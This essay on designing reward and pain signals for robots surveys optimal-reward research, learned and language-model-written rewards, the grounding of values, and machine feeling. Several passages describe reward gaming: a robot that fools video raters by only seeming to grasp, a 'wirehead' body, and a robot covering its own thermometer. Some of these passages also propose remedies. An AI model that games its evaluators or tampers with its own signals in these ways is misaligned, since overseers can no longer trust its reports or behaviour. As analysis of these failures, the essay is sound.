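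In their first experiment, Singh and colleagues put food and water in two randomly chosen corners of a grid of 36 squares. The learner's fitness rose by 1 for every step it wasn't hungry. A thirsty learner couldn't eat, and after drinking, it had a 10% chance per step of becoming thirsty again. The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. It punished a hungry learner by an extra 0.04 for also being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness.

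Every reward that outperformed the best purely fitness-based reward punished thirst. With a reward for eating alone, the learner has to discover that drinking now lets it eat later, whereas punishing thirst gives it immediate feedback. The punishment was useful only within a narrow range. When it was larger, the learner did worse because it kept itself from getting thirsty and ate too rarely.

A later experiment shows how badly a learner can do when its reward is simply its fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, put a simulated bird in a grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one of them, and after the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of another. The bird could see a worm only when it stood on the same square, and could not remember which corridors it had already checked. The team scored it by the number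 of worms it ate in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| For eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moved at random | 60.5 |
| Best found: 0.147 for eating, plus 0.989 × novelty | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating got stuck because its model of the world predicted worms where it had eaten before. With an added reward for novelty, the bird checked the corridors in turn, even though its model kept predicting worms in the wrong places. Novelty is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action on the same square. Novelty had a weight of 0.989, so a move the bird had not made for ten steps gave a reward of 0.989 × 0.9 = 0.89, about six times the reward for a meal.

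The best reward differs from fitness because the learner has limits, such as a short life, poor memory or shallow planning. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) tested this in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* with a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. When it couldn't plan at all, it moved at random, so no reward helped. When it could plan eight steps ahead, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, a reward for eating was already optimal. In between, adding a reward for novelty helped a lot, in some cases at least as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that a learner without limits would never need a reward that differs from the designer's goal.

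None of these experiments involved damage, but the same reasoning applies to the strength of a pain signal. Suppose the heater robot's owner counts the rooms it cleans before it wears out. Each burn reduces that number by 10, and each detour around the heater reduces it by 3. The robot has a learning rate of 0.1 and takes the detour once its expected harm exceeds 3. If the pain signal is 10, equal to the true loss, the expected harm after each burn is 1, then 1.9, 2.7 and 3.4, so the robot burns itself four times. If the signal is 40, four times the true loss, the expected harm is 4 after the first burn. The robot then takes three detours instead of burning itself three more times, and cleans 30 − 9 = 21 more rooms.

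Exaggerating the signal also has a drawback. Each contact with a lukewarm radiator wears the robot by 1 room, but the exaggerated signal is 4. After 14 contacts, the robot starts making a 3-room detour to avoid 1 room of wear. The best exaggeration depends on how many heaters and radiators the robot will meet, so the formula averages over environments. A robot with a learning rate of 1 would need no exaggeration, since a single accurate signal would raise its expected harm to 10.

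On this view, pain itself is a proxy for the end of the robot's working life. A burn tends to bring that end closer, just as eating tends to bring an animal closer to having offspring. Singh and colleagues conclude that rewards for food and rewards for play differ only in how directly they are linked to evolutionary success.

### Letting an algorithm find the reward

Trying out every reward takes a lot of computation. In another experiment, in which learners had to open boxes to get food, Singh's group tested 54,000 rewards in 200 sampled environments each, for a total of more than ten million learner lifetimes.

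Two later methods search more selectively. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolves rewards written as small programs, and reports that some of them help a learner more than the natural reward for the task. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) adjust the reward during a single agent's lifetime. They calculate which small change to the reward would improve the agent's score on the designer's goal, and change the reward in that direction. This suits a robot better than evolution does, because a robot has only one body. But the robot still has to receive the designer's score, and if a burn doesn't affect that score, the method has no basis for strengthening the pain signal.

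Zeyu Zheng, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues replaced the simple formula with a neural network in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020). Their network computes each reward from the learner's whole history. They trained it over many simulated lives so that learners who followed its rewards collected more of the task's own reward. In one test, a learner could collect three kinds of object. Their values changed from life to life, but one kind was never worth having. The trained network's rewards discouraged every new learner from touching that kind and encouraged the learner to try an object of uncertain value.

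The heater robot needs this kind of division. Its built-in signal should cover dangers found in every home, and it should learn what varies from home to home. The learned reward also worked for agents with a different set of actions, because it specified what to achieve rather than how to move. Those agents could not have used a stored set of movements. But the dangers the built-in signal covers depend on the training environments. If no training home has a staircase, nothing in training would teach the network to punish going near one.

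### Rewards from people and language models

People often find it easier to judge a movement than to write a formula for it. A person can watch two short clips of a robot and pick the better one, and a program can then fit a reward model to many such choices. The usual formula is

probability of choosing clip 1 = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the model's total reward for clip 1 minus its total for clip 2. If people pick the first clip 88% of the time, d is about 2. The robot then learns from the model's rewards as if they came from a sensor.

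People who judge a robot's behavior can reward only what they see. *Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Someone who judges videos of the heater robot may likewise prefer the fast route past the bars, because the heat doesn't show on the recording. Adding the temperature reading to the screen would help, but the person would still need to know what temperature the bumper can withstand.

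A language model can write a robot's reward function. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4 the code of a simulated environment and a written description of the task, and GPT-4 wrote several reward functions as code. The system trained a controller on each one, scored the results, and returned the scores with some training statistics so that GPT-4 could write better versions. The resulting rewards beat ones written by human experts on 83% of the 29 simulated tasks.

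This is the search that Singh and colleagues defined, with a language model proposing the candidate rewards. It still needs an outer measure to score them. If the score counts only speed, a reward that makes the robot slam its feet into the ground can score highest, because the simulator doesn't penalise joint wear. *DrEureka* (2024) applied the method to real robots, including a robot dog that balanced on a yoga ball. It also prompts the language model for safe behaviour, so a written instruction does part of what a damage sensor would do. The instruction can discourage violent movements in general, but it gives the robot no information about wear in a particular joint, such as its left knee.

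*ReWiND* (2025) instead trains a reward model that compares a video of the robot with a written instruction and estimates how far the task has progressed. Because the training data contains few failures, the model also learns from successful recordings played backwards, in which picking up a cup becomes putting it down. This works for task progress but not for damage, because reversing a successful recording doesn't show what a burned bumper looks like, and a burn may not be visible.

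A language model has learned from text that heaters burn and stairs are dangerous, so it can propose warnings before the heater robot has had any accident. Damage sensors are better for measuring what happens to that robot's particular body.

### Must a robot start with concepts?

All four sources leave open how much to build in. Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005), in *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, argue that animals have a great deal built in. They start from Hume's observation that one can't derive an "ought" from an "is". A mother treats her infant as something to care for, a predator treats the same infant as food, and a parasite treats it as a home. All three can receive the same sensory data, so no general-purpose learning method could extract the infant's value to each of them from that data. The brain must add it.

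Tooby and colleagues also argue, more contentiously, that built-in values require innate concepts. On their account, an animal that values distance from snakes needs a way to pick out snakes, so it must have an innate concept of a snake, even if only a sketchy one. A single scale of value also can't serve every purpose, because the qualities that make something good to eat are different from those that make a good friend. They therefore expect separate built-in criteria, with their own concepts, for food, mates, children, predators and much else.

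Evidence about fear also suggests that children don't learn their fears by a general method. If they did, children in American cities should come to fear cars, stoves and stairs. They rarely do, but they often fear snakes, spiders and the dark, which seldom harm them.

The first step holds for the heater robot, whose camera image contains nothing bad. But the robot meets that requirement with a single temperature limit, and it learns for itself to link orange bars with readings above that limit. Tooby and colleagues accept that animals can derive new values from built-in ones in this way, and that some innate concepts may need only one simple cue to get started. They say the real dispute is about how large the built-in core must be.

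Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argues for a small built-in core in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. A brain learns most of its concepts, and nobody can predict which connections will hold each one. A genome therefore can't contain an instruction such as "when this person thinks about death, produce fear", because it can't specify where that thought will be. It can connect a simple detector to the nerve cells of the eye, whose position is predictable. Turner also responds to the objection that concepts might always form in the same relative places. He points out that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas yet still care about other people, so a circuit that detects the concept of a person in a fixed place can't explain why people care.

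The heater robot's designer is in the same position before training. The temperature sensor has a known address, such as input 7 on the circuit board, so the designer can easily write the rule "input 7 above the limit is bad". The designer can't write "bad if neuron 4,812 responds", because nobody knows yet which neurons will respond to heaters. The same problem arose with the seven Darwin VII subjects, which sorted their blocks in similar ways despite having very different patterns of connections.

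Commenters on Turner's post raised several objections. One replied that evolution had complex control systems for hunger and other bodily needs long before it had large brains, and could attach new learning to those systems instead of to raw sensation. Another proposed "proxy matching", in which a crude innate detector responds to roughly the right things early in life and so selects the learned concept that later replaces it. Imprinting works like this, and can fail when the crude detector picks the wrong object. A third commenter wrote that, in more recent research on the fear of snakes, the innate part is a tendency to pay attention to snake-like shapes, which makes fear more likely to become attached to them.

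In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the neuroscience and AI researcher Steven Byrnes describes how a small set of innate circuits could train a large set of learned values. In his account, these circuits sit in older parts of the brain and react to simple signals. Predictors elsewhere in the brain learn to forecast those reactions from the brain's current thoughts, and the innate circuits correct the forecasts when they are wrong. The circuits don't need information about where the brain represents each concept, because each predictor receives a broad range of signals and learns which ones matter.

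The heater robot works this way. Its temperature limit is the innate circuit, and H is the predictor. The limit takes one line of code, while a network that predicts burns from images may have millions of connections. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates a similar ratio for people, with thousands of lines of code for the innate reward circuitry and millions or billions to describe everything an adult wants. The drawback is that the robot plans with the predictor, and *Reward Function Design* notes that such a predictor diverges from the true reward in situations unlike those it was trained on.

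Stairs are a harder case for a small core of built-in signals. The robot's body sensors don't signal harm until it is already falling, and the first fall may destroy it. A snake's bite poses the same problem for an animal. Tooby and colleagues have the better argument when the first mistake could be fatal, so the robot should have a built-in response to drops. That response needs very little conceptual knowledge, only a range sensor pointed at the floor and a rule that treats a missing echo as dangerous. This is consistent with Turner's argument because the sensor's address is known.

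A designer who builds in a warning also has to decide whether experience can change it. Suppose the robot leaves the factory with a tag of 0.8 on orange light but no permanent punishment for it. The tag would fade after a few harmless approaches to a cold heater, just as a learned tag would. Singh and colleagues mention a general result: some extra rewards, called shaping rewards, are equivalent to different starting values, which further learning erases. A permanent punishment for orange light wouldn't fade, so the robot would never learn to ignore an orange lamp. For drops, a permanent punishment is better, because harmless staircases are rare and a mistake is very damaging.

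Robots also have an option that Turner says genomes lack. An engineer can install a trained image network and keep it fixed, so that its output for "stairs" is always in the same place. A built-in rule can then refer to stairs directly, before the robot has seen any. The approach suits dangers that people have named and photographed in large numbers. It won't detect the slightly loose floorboard that jams a particular robot's left wheel, so the robot has to learn about that from its own motor current.

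## The grounding problem for a robot's values

Someone choosing a robot's built-in signals could just as easily choose their opposites. Suppose someone reverses the sign of the heater robot's pain signal and changes nothing else. After many burns, the glow's tag settles at −0.8 instead of 0.8, and the hum's at −0.72 instead of 0.72. The robot still chooses the action with the lowest expected harm, so it drives toward the hum, waits for the glow and presses its bumper against the bars. The program contains no error, and the robot predicts burns as accurately as before.

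The minus sign means little by itself. If the programmer also makes the robot choose the highest number instead of the lowest, the robot avoids the heater again, and an observer couldn't tell it from the original. The badness of a burn therefore depends on how the number affects behaviour, that is, on whether the robot does more or less of whatever led to the burn. But a program that produces approach is as complete as one that produces avoidance, and neither contains a reason to prefer the other, which leaves open what makes avoidance correct.

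The flipped robot will soon melt its bumper, but breaking down early is a failure only if the robot ought to last. Engineers want a fuse to melt and a crash-test car to crumple. An owner who wants to know how many burns a bumper can survive would prefer the flipped robot. If the correct sign is whichever one the owner or designer wants, the robot's evaluations concern their good rather than its own. The grounding problem for values is the question of what, if anything, makes a robot's evaluations concern the robot's own good.

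### A comparison with symbol grounding

The name "grounding problem" comes from a related problem that the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry leads only to more symbols. A computer that only manipulates symbols is in the same position, and its symbols have meaning only for the people who read them. Harnad proposed connecting the basic symbols to categories that the system learns from its senses. Once the system has grounded "horse" and "stripes" in this way, it can learn what a zebra is from the description "a horse with stripes".

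The heater robot does well by Harnad's standard because its chain of tags ends at a thermometer instead of circling back on itself. But the flipped robot has exactly the same chain. Both robots have a signal about heat, yet one of them seeks heat out. A connection to a sensor can determine what a signal refers to without determining whether that thing is good or bad, or for whom.

### Tracking damage, having a stake and feeling

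People often confuse three questions about robot pain: whether the signal tracks damage, whether damage matters to the robot, and whether the robot feels anything. The answers can differ. A smoke detector tracks fire well, but the fire matters to the people in the house, not to the detector. An injury matters a great deal to a child born without nociception, even though no signal tracks it. It also matters a great deal to a patient under general anaesthesia, whose nociceptors track the injury even though the patient feels nothing.

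An engineer can test whether a signal tracks damage by comparing it with the state of a robot's bumper, but even this test needs a standard for what the signal should indicate. For example, a loose wire can make a thermometer read 200 °C in a cool room. If a signal meant only whatever regularly caused it, and the wire stayed loose, the reading would accurately signal a loose wire. The engineer can call it a false alarm only by appealing to the thermometer's purpose, which is to measure temperature. A robot's designer can supply that purpose, but animals have no designer, so some philosophers look for the purpose in evolution.

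### Can a value system decide what is good?

In *What's Value Worth?* (1997), the developmental psychologist Julie Rutkowska asked whether a value system like the one in Edelman's robots was a "vestigial ghost in the machine", a smaller version of the old idea of a little judge inside the head. Rohde and Di Paolo take up her criticism in *“Value Signals” and Adaptation*. A module with fixed criteria can handle only the situations its designer foresaw, and it depends on dedicated sensors staying intact. Rutkowska calls attributing its criteria to evolution "buck passing".

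Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, apply the criticism to a case very similar to the sign flip. Suppose one module in an animal made food good for it, and a mutation changed the module's rule from "food is good" to "poison is good". Poison would then have positive value for the mutant even while killing it, which they consider absurd. In their view, poison could become good for the animal only if its whole body changed so that it thrived on poison. Their example is a patient who takes rising doses of a drug until he depends on an amount that would kill most people. The drug has become good for him because his metabolism has changed, and no module had to relabel it.

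A robot's body can also affect whether a signal should count as good or bad. Some molten-salt batteries work only at several hundred degrees. If an engineer replaced the heater robot's ordinary battery with one of these, a high battery temperature would become necessary instead of dangerous, and the engineer would be right to change that signal from bad to good.

The argument refutes the view that a value system's output determines what is good. It is less effective against robots like Edelman's, because a value system can steer learning without determining what is good for the robot, just as the mutant could treat poison as good and be mistaken. Edelman's team needed only a signal that made Darwin VII learn, and never had to claim that badly conducting blocks were bad for it.

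### A value signal that lost its meaning

Rohde and Di Paolo also doubted that a value signal could steer learning reliably, and built a small simulation to show how it could fail. Their robot had two wheels and two light sensors, pointing 60 degrees to the left and right. The sensors detected only whether a light was in view, not how far away it was. They used simulated evolution to select robots that drove up to a series of lights and produced a value signal that rose as they got closer. At this stage, the signal had no effect on how the robot drove.

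The robot they analysed had a very simple network, and its value signal had only three levels:

| Sensors that detect the light | Value signal |
|---|---|
| Neither, or only the right | about 0 |
| Both | about 0.5 |
| Only the left | about 0.8 |

By itself, this signal amounts to "light on the left sensor is good, and light on the right sensor is bad". Yet it tracked the robot's distance from the light surprisingly well because of how the robot drove. The robot turned right until its left sensor detected the light. As it approached, the left sensor always detected the light, while the right one detected it on and off. Finally, the robot circled the light with only the left sensor active, so light on that sensor alone usually meant that the robot had reached the light.

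Rohde and Di Paolo then made the signal the sole guide to further change, as a value system is supposed to be. They kept the wiring that produced the signal fixed, let the connections from the sensors to the motors evolve, and selected for a high signal. Light-seeking quickly deteriorated. After 50 generations, the robot avoided the light by driving around it in a large circle. This was the best way to raise the signal, since light on the left sensor alone gives 0.8 at any distance. In this process, which they call semantic drift, the signal changes the robot's behaviour, and the new behaviour changes what the signal correlates with.

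In another test, the driving and the signal evolved together. Both were worse on average than when a good driving strategy stayed fixed and only the signal evolved, apparently because small changes in driving kept spoiling the estimate.

The light-seeking robot's signal was connected to distance only through the robot's own way of driving. A damage sensor such as a bumper thermometer has a physical connection to harm, because heat above a certain limit melts the plastic however the robot drives and whatever it learns. Rohde and Di Paolo accept that a designer can fix a signal's meaning rigidly enough for a value system to work, but they argue that the robot then can't develop new values for situations nobody foresaw. The heater robot can learn to avoid new things, but only as means to the ends its designer gave it.

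The physical connection also covers only the part of the robot that carries the sensor. If the robot learns to reverse past the bars, a low pain signal from its front thermometer no longer means that the robot is undamaged. This is semantic drift, even though the sensor still works. A designer should therefore check which of the robot's habits the link between signal and harm depends on, and whether learning can change them.

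### Machines that can perish

If a value system can't determine what is good, something else must. Di Paolo and colleagues look for it in precariousness, the condition of a process that would stop if it didn't keep itself going. For example, a living cell constantly rebuilds its own molecules and membrane, and falls apart when it stops. Di Paolo and colleagues define the value of a situation by how it affects the process's ability to continue. The organism also has to monitor how close it is to the point where it can't continue, and act to stay away from that point. Otherwise, things could be good or bad for the organism without it evaluating them.

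By this definition, a burn isn't bad for the heater robot in the way it is bad for a mouse. The robot can sit switched off for a year and then work as before. A burn damages its bumper, which the robot's own activity neither builds nor repairs. A robot that had to keep repairing itself would come closer to meeting the definition.

As a first step, Di Paolo and colleagues describe a simulated robot without a value system. Its artificial neurons adjusted their connections whenever their activity left a target range. Artificial evolution had selected robots that approached lights and whose neurons stayed in that range. When the experimenters swapped the left and right sensors, the robot at first drove away from the light. Its neurons then left their range and changed their connections until the robot approached the light again. No robot had faced such a swap during evolution. Di Paolo and colleagues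 conclude that light has positive value for this robot and that no single component contains that value.

The experiment shows that a robot can repair an evaluation without a separate evaluator. It is weaker evidence that the value is the robot's own, because the experimenters had selected for approaching lights and could presumably have bred a robot that restored its avoidance of them instead. The robot also regulated its neurons to keep them within a range, but it did not perish if they stayed outside it, so strictly speaking it had nothing to lose.

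In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio complain that research on intelligence concentrates on achieving goals and leaves open whose goals they are. They propose that a machine in an unpredictable world should have the overarching goal of preserving itself, as organisms do by keeping their bodies in a state compatible with life. In *Artificial consciousness*, Chella (2023) explains how homeostatic rewards could make this work. A disturbance that moved the robot away from its stable state might correspond to a negative feeling, and one that moved it closer to that state might correspond to a positive feeling.

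Vulnerability makes damage matter in a way that it doesn't for a robot with a free supply of spare bumpers. But a designer can reverse a homeostatic drive as easily as a pain signal. The robot will then work toward its own breakdown, which is bad for the robot only if its survival was already good. Vulnerability is also harder to give a robot than it sounds. If the owner saves the robot's program every night and can load it into a new body, it isn't obvious what perishes when the old body melts.

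In *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents*, Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) propose robots that judge for themselves what is good or bad for them and for others. The robots would base these judgements on an artificial physiology of essential variables and simulated hormones. Robots with different upbringings would then develop different values, and each robot's values would be connected to the rest of its controller. But a simulated hormone can't run out unless a programmer decides that it should, so by Di Paolo's standard such a robot still has nothing at stake.

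Grounding values in precariousness has its own problems. A person can take sleeping pills to die while their body fights to survive, and an immune system can attack its own body. Di Paolo and colleagues use such cases to argue that one living being can contain several self-sustaining processes with conflicting values, but they leave open how these processes form a single self. They add that smoking can be valuable to a smoker for reasons unrelated to survival. Their account also needs the premise that continuing is good for a self-sustaining process. Without it, we can use precariousness to work out when a process will end, but not to conclude that the ending is bad.

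### Evolutionary history, or no further grounding

Evolution gives another reason to call the flipped sign wrong. The philosopher Ruth Millikan argued in the 1980s that the purpose of a biological trait is whatever earlier copies of it did that helped them get passed on. On this view, pain that made an animal's ancestors avoid fire is *for* avoiding fire, and a mutant that enjoys burns has a defect, even if it is the only one of its kind. The view also explains false alarms, because a signal can fail to serve its purpose.

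In robots, a purpose that comes from evolution still traces back to people. Acerbi and Parisi wrote the rule that penalised their simulated organisms for moving while damaged. If they had rewarded this instead, evolution would have favoured the opposite response. Ackley and Littman set no such score, but they still wrote the rules that decided what killed their agents. An evolved signal therefore comes less directly from the designer than a typed one does, but it isn't clearly the robot's own. It is also odd for a signal's purpose to depend so much on its history. If a programmer typed the same connections that evolution had produced, the two robots would behave identically and suffer identical burns, yet only one robot's signal would have an evolved purpose.

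The responses that evolution has favoured can also conflict with an organism's own survival. Moss (2016), in *Genes, affect, and reason*, points out that female salmon exhaust themselves to the point of death when they reproduce, and that some male spiders offer themselves to their mates as food. Evolution has favoured these responses because they helped offspring. The salmon's exhaustion is therefore good if evolutionary history determines what is good, but bad if the organism's own survival does. Moss uses such cases to argue that affect depends on biological reproduction as much as on survival, and that a robot without genes or a biological body has affect in name only, with narrow goals selected by a programmer.

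A deflationary reply is that this extra grounding is unnecessary. If a signal tracks damage and helps the robot avoid it, it does what pain does in animals, and there is nothing more to explain. Moss cites the roboticists Cynthia Breazeal and Rodney Brooks, who say their robots' emotions aren't fake, since these serve a purpose like that of their natural counterparts, though they don't claim the emotions are indistinguishable from ours. Flipping the sign of the heater robot's pain signal would then be wrong relative to a stated aim, such as keeping the robot working for five years.

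The aim of five years' service is enough for an engineer, and tests can show whether the robot meets it. But it doesn't answer the original question, because the aim belongs to the owner. A defender can answer that people didn't choose their built-in aims either, and that an animal's dislike of burns is its own even though it came from evolution. That answer shows that a value can come from outside and still be one's own. It doesn't explain how the animal differs from the heater robot, either in what it has done with the value or in what it has at stake.

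### A reference point in the body's own end

Balduzzi, in a preprint from October 2026, proposes a standard that no designer has to choose. He starts from responsiveness, which is how much a system's actions would change if its internal settings changed slightly. A table of these sensitivities, called the Jacobian, has an overall size ‖J‖, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. As a system breaks down, its actions stop responding and the size falls toward zero. Balduzzi calls the states in which it reaches zero the terminal set, which for an animal is roughly death. He measures how far a system is from this end by

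λ = log ‖J‖

which falls without limit as the end approaches. Valence is the rate at which λ changes, counting only the changes that come through internal inputs, such as damage receptors, signals of the energy reserve and forecasts based on them.

In the simplest version of his model, with its constant set to 1, a signal S of the energy reserve scales all activity by S / (S + 1). λ falls by about 0.03 when S drops from 4 to 3.5, and by about 0.41 when S drops from 1 to 0.5. According to the theory, losing the same half unit therefore feels about 14 times as bad when the reserve is low. The theory also predicts that the loss isn't felt if something blocks the signal.

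Balduzzi used a simulated body to test whether valence depends on the energy reserve itself or on the signal of its level. When he cut off the body's energy supply and blocked the signal, the reserve ran down exactly as it did with the signal intact, but valence stayed at zero. When he instead lowered the signal artificially, valence turned negative at once, although the reserve was still full. The body then foraged less, which caused an actual energy shortage.

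He did the same for pain in a body with 32 locations and an injury at one of them:

| Simulated body | Damage | Negative valence | Similar human condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact and injured | yes | yes | ordinary pain |
| Injured, with no receptors | yes, and more of it | no | inborn absence of nociception |
| Injured, with receptors that don't affect overall activity | yes | no | asymbolia |
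| Uninjured, with receptors driven artificially | no | yes | phantom limb pain |

These results illustrate the theory more than they support it. Balduzzi himself says that they follow from his definitions and from settings he chose by hand. The match with asymbolia is also loose, because his simulated body still withdrew from injury, whereas people with asymbolia often don't.

His account does settle the sign flip. A burn that brings a self-sustaining system closer to its end is bad for it, whatever sign a programmer gives the signal. Balduzzi's reason is that such a system drifts toward its end unless it acts, so getting closer means that its effort to persist is failing. But the flipped robot makes no effort to persist. Reaching the heater counts as a success for it, so the objection from the crash-test car applies again.

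Balduzzi does not count a battery-powered robot that recharges itself as self-sustaining, because it responds at full strength until the battery cuts out. A robot would count if its responses weakened gradually as its charge fell and it had learned to recharge. Whether it had valence would then depend on whether it was also a single experiencing subject. An engineer could meet the first condition by making the motors and sensors respond more weakly on a low battery, but that seems too small a change to give a machine a stake in its own future.

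### Why a robot might silence its sensors

In a later experiment, Balduzzi let the simulated body learn how strongly its receptors should affect its activity. He first scored it on its energy and intact tissue, leaving out the receptors' effect. The body learned to protect the injured part and to rest, and it lost less tissue than before training. Injuries that took more resources to repair hurt more. He then trained another body to maximise λ itself, which includes the receptors' effect. This body learned to become more active everywhere when injured. The injury felt good at first, but then the energy reserve collapsed and the body lost the tissue.

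Balduzzi calls the second body a wirehead, a term for a system that stimulates its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal is meant to encourage. Both bodies had the same terminal set, yet one of them ruined itself. What they learned depended on the score Balduzzi had written. Even if the system's own end determines what is good for it, a designer still has to make the system pursue that good.

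The heater robot could do something similar by using an ordinary arm to press a piece of cork over its bumper thermometer before it takes the short route past the bars. The pain signal would then stay at zero even as the bumper melted, and the route would be worth its full reward of 10. Even if the effort of fitting the cork subtracted 1 point, the robot would score 9, compared with 1 for the safe route.

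A robot that chooses actions by its pain signal can improve that signal by covering its thermometer, even if it has no wish to deceive anyone. Changing how pain affects the choice doesn't prevent this. When the covered thermometer registers no pain, a weighted penalty is zero, a separate harm predictor learns to expect zero, and any cap on pain is met. A simple learner would discover this only if it covered the thermometer by accident, but a robot that plans with a model of its own sensors could work it out in advance.

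A designer can put the thermometer and its wiring out of the arm's reach, or have the robot treat a missing signal as damage, as the Hong Kong skin does when a status pulse fails to arrive. The second measure doesn't prevent the robot from covering the thermometer with cork, since the covered thermometer still sends its pulses. A better remedy is to have the robot score its plans by the predicted temperature of the bumper instead of the predicted reading. The bumper reaches 150 °C with or without the cork, so covering the thermometer doesn't improve the score. This follows Balduzzi's distinction between a score for the body's condition and one that included the effect of the signal. The remedy works only if the robot's model of its body is accurate and the robot can't improve its score by changing the model instead.

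Weakening a pain signal isn't always tampering. Balduzzi also gave the simulated body a connection that let hunger alter its response to injury. All ten simulated bodies learned to use this connection to rest less when hurt if they were hungry. The hungrier bodies lost more tissue, but they could keep foraging. A robot that has to cross a hot floor to reach its only charger may likewise need to override its pain signal briefly. Whether it does should depend on the body's needs, including the damage it is about to take, and not on how much doing so would improve the signal.

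### Is anything felt?

A robot could have a correct, tamper-proof damage signal and still feel nothing. Functionalists define mental states by their causes and effects. For them, pain is a state that damage causes and that makes its owner want it to stop, distracts the owner from other tasks and changes the owner's preferences. They think anything with such a state would be in pain, whether it was made of silicon or nerves. The heater robot's signal has some of these effects, but nothing in the robot amounts to wanting the signal to stop.

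Critics object that a machine could have all these causes and effects and feel nothing. Functionalists reply that nobody could ever detect a difference that has no effect on anything, including what the machine reports. The critics can accept that and still hold that the difference is real, so the exchange doesn't settle the matter.

In *Why You Can't Make a Computer That Feels Pain* (1978), the philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that the everyday concept of pain contradicts itself. People assume that pain is awful by its nature and that nobody can be wrong about being in pain. But some patients on morphine say that they still have the pain and no longer mind it. Either they are wrong about being in pain or pain needn't be awful. Dennett concluded that nothing could satisfy both assumptions, so a robot's failure to do so doesn't show a special limit on machines. A robot might count as feeling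 pain under a better theory, although that theory would have to give up something people now consider obvious.

Asymbolia is a similar case that both sides can use. A functionalist can take it as evidence that the awfulness of pain consists in its influence on motivation, since patients whose pain no longer motivates them don't suffer from it. A robot's damage signal can have this kind of influence. An opponent can answer that these patients still have a sensation. Their condition shows that a sensation can stop being awful when it loses its influence, but it doesn't show that giving a number that influence would produce a sensation.

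Balduzzi holds that only self-sustaining subjects can feel. This rules out his own simulation, because the computer that runs it gets its power from outside. He names findings that would refute his view, such as damage that hurts without being signalled, or valence in a system that doesn't sustain itself. The first can be tested in people, who can report what they feel. A robot's report is much weaker evidence, because a programmer can make it say "OUCH!", as Feng and Zeng did.

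"Today's robots lack feelings," Man and Damasio write in a passage that appears in Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. They hope to change this by building robots that can sense threats to their own existence. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, as Chella reports, would suspend research on artificial consciousness until 2050, because a conscious machine might be able to suffer. Man and Damasio's proposal is the kind of work he wants to stop if they are right about what produces feeling, but on Moss's view a robot built that way could not suffer.
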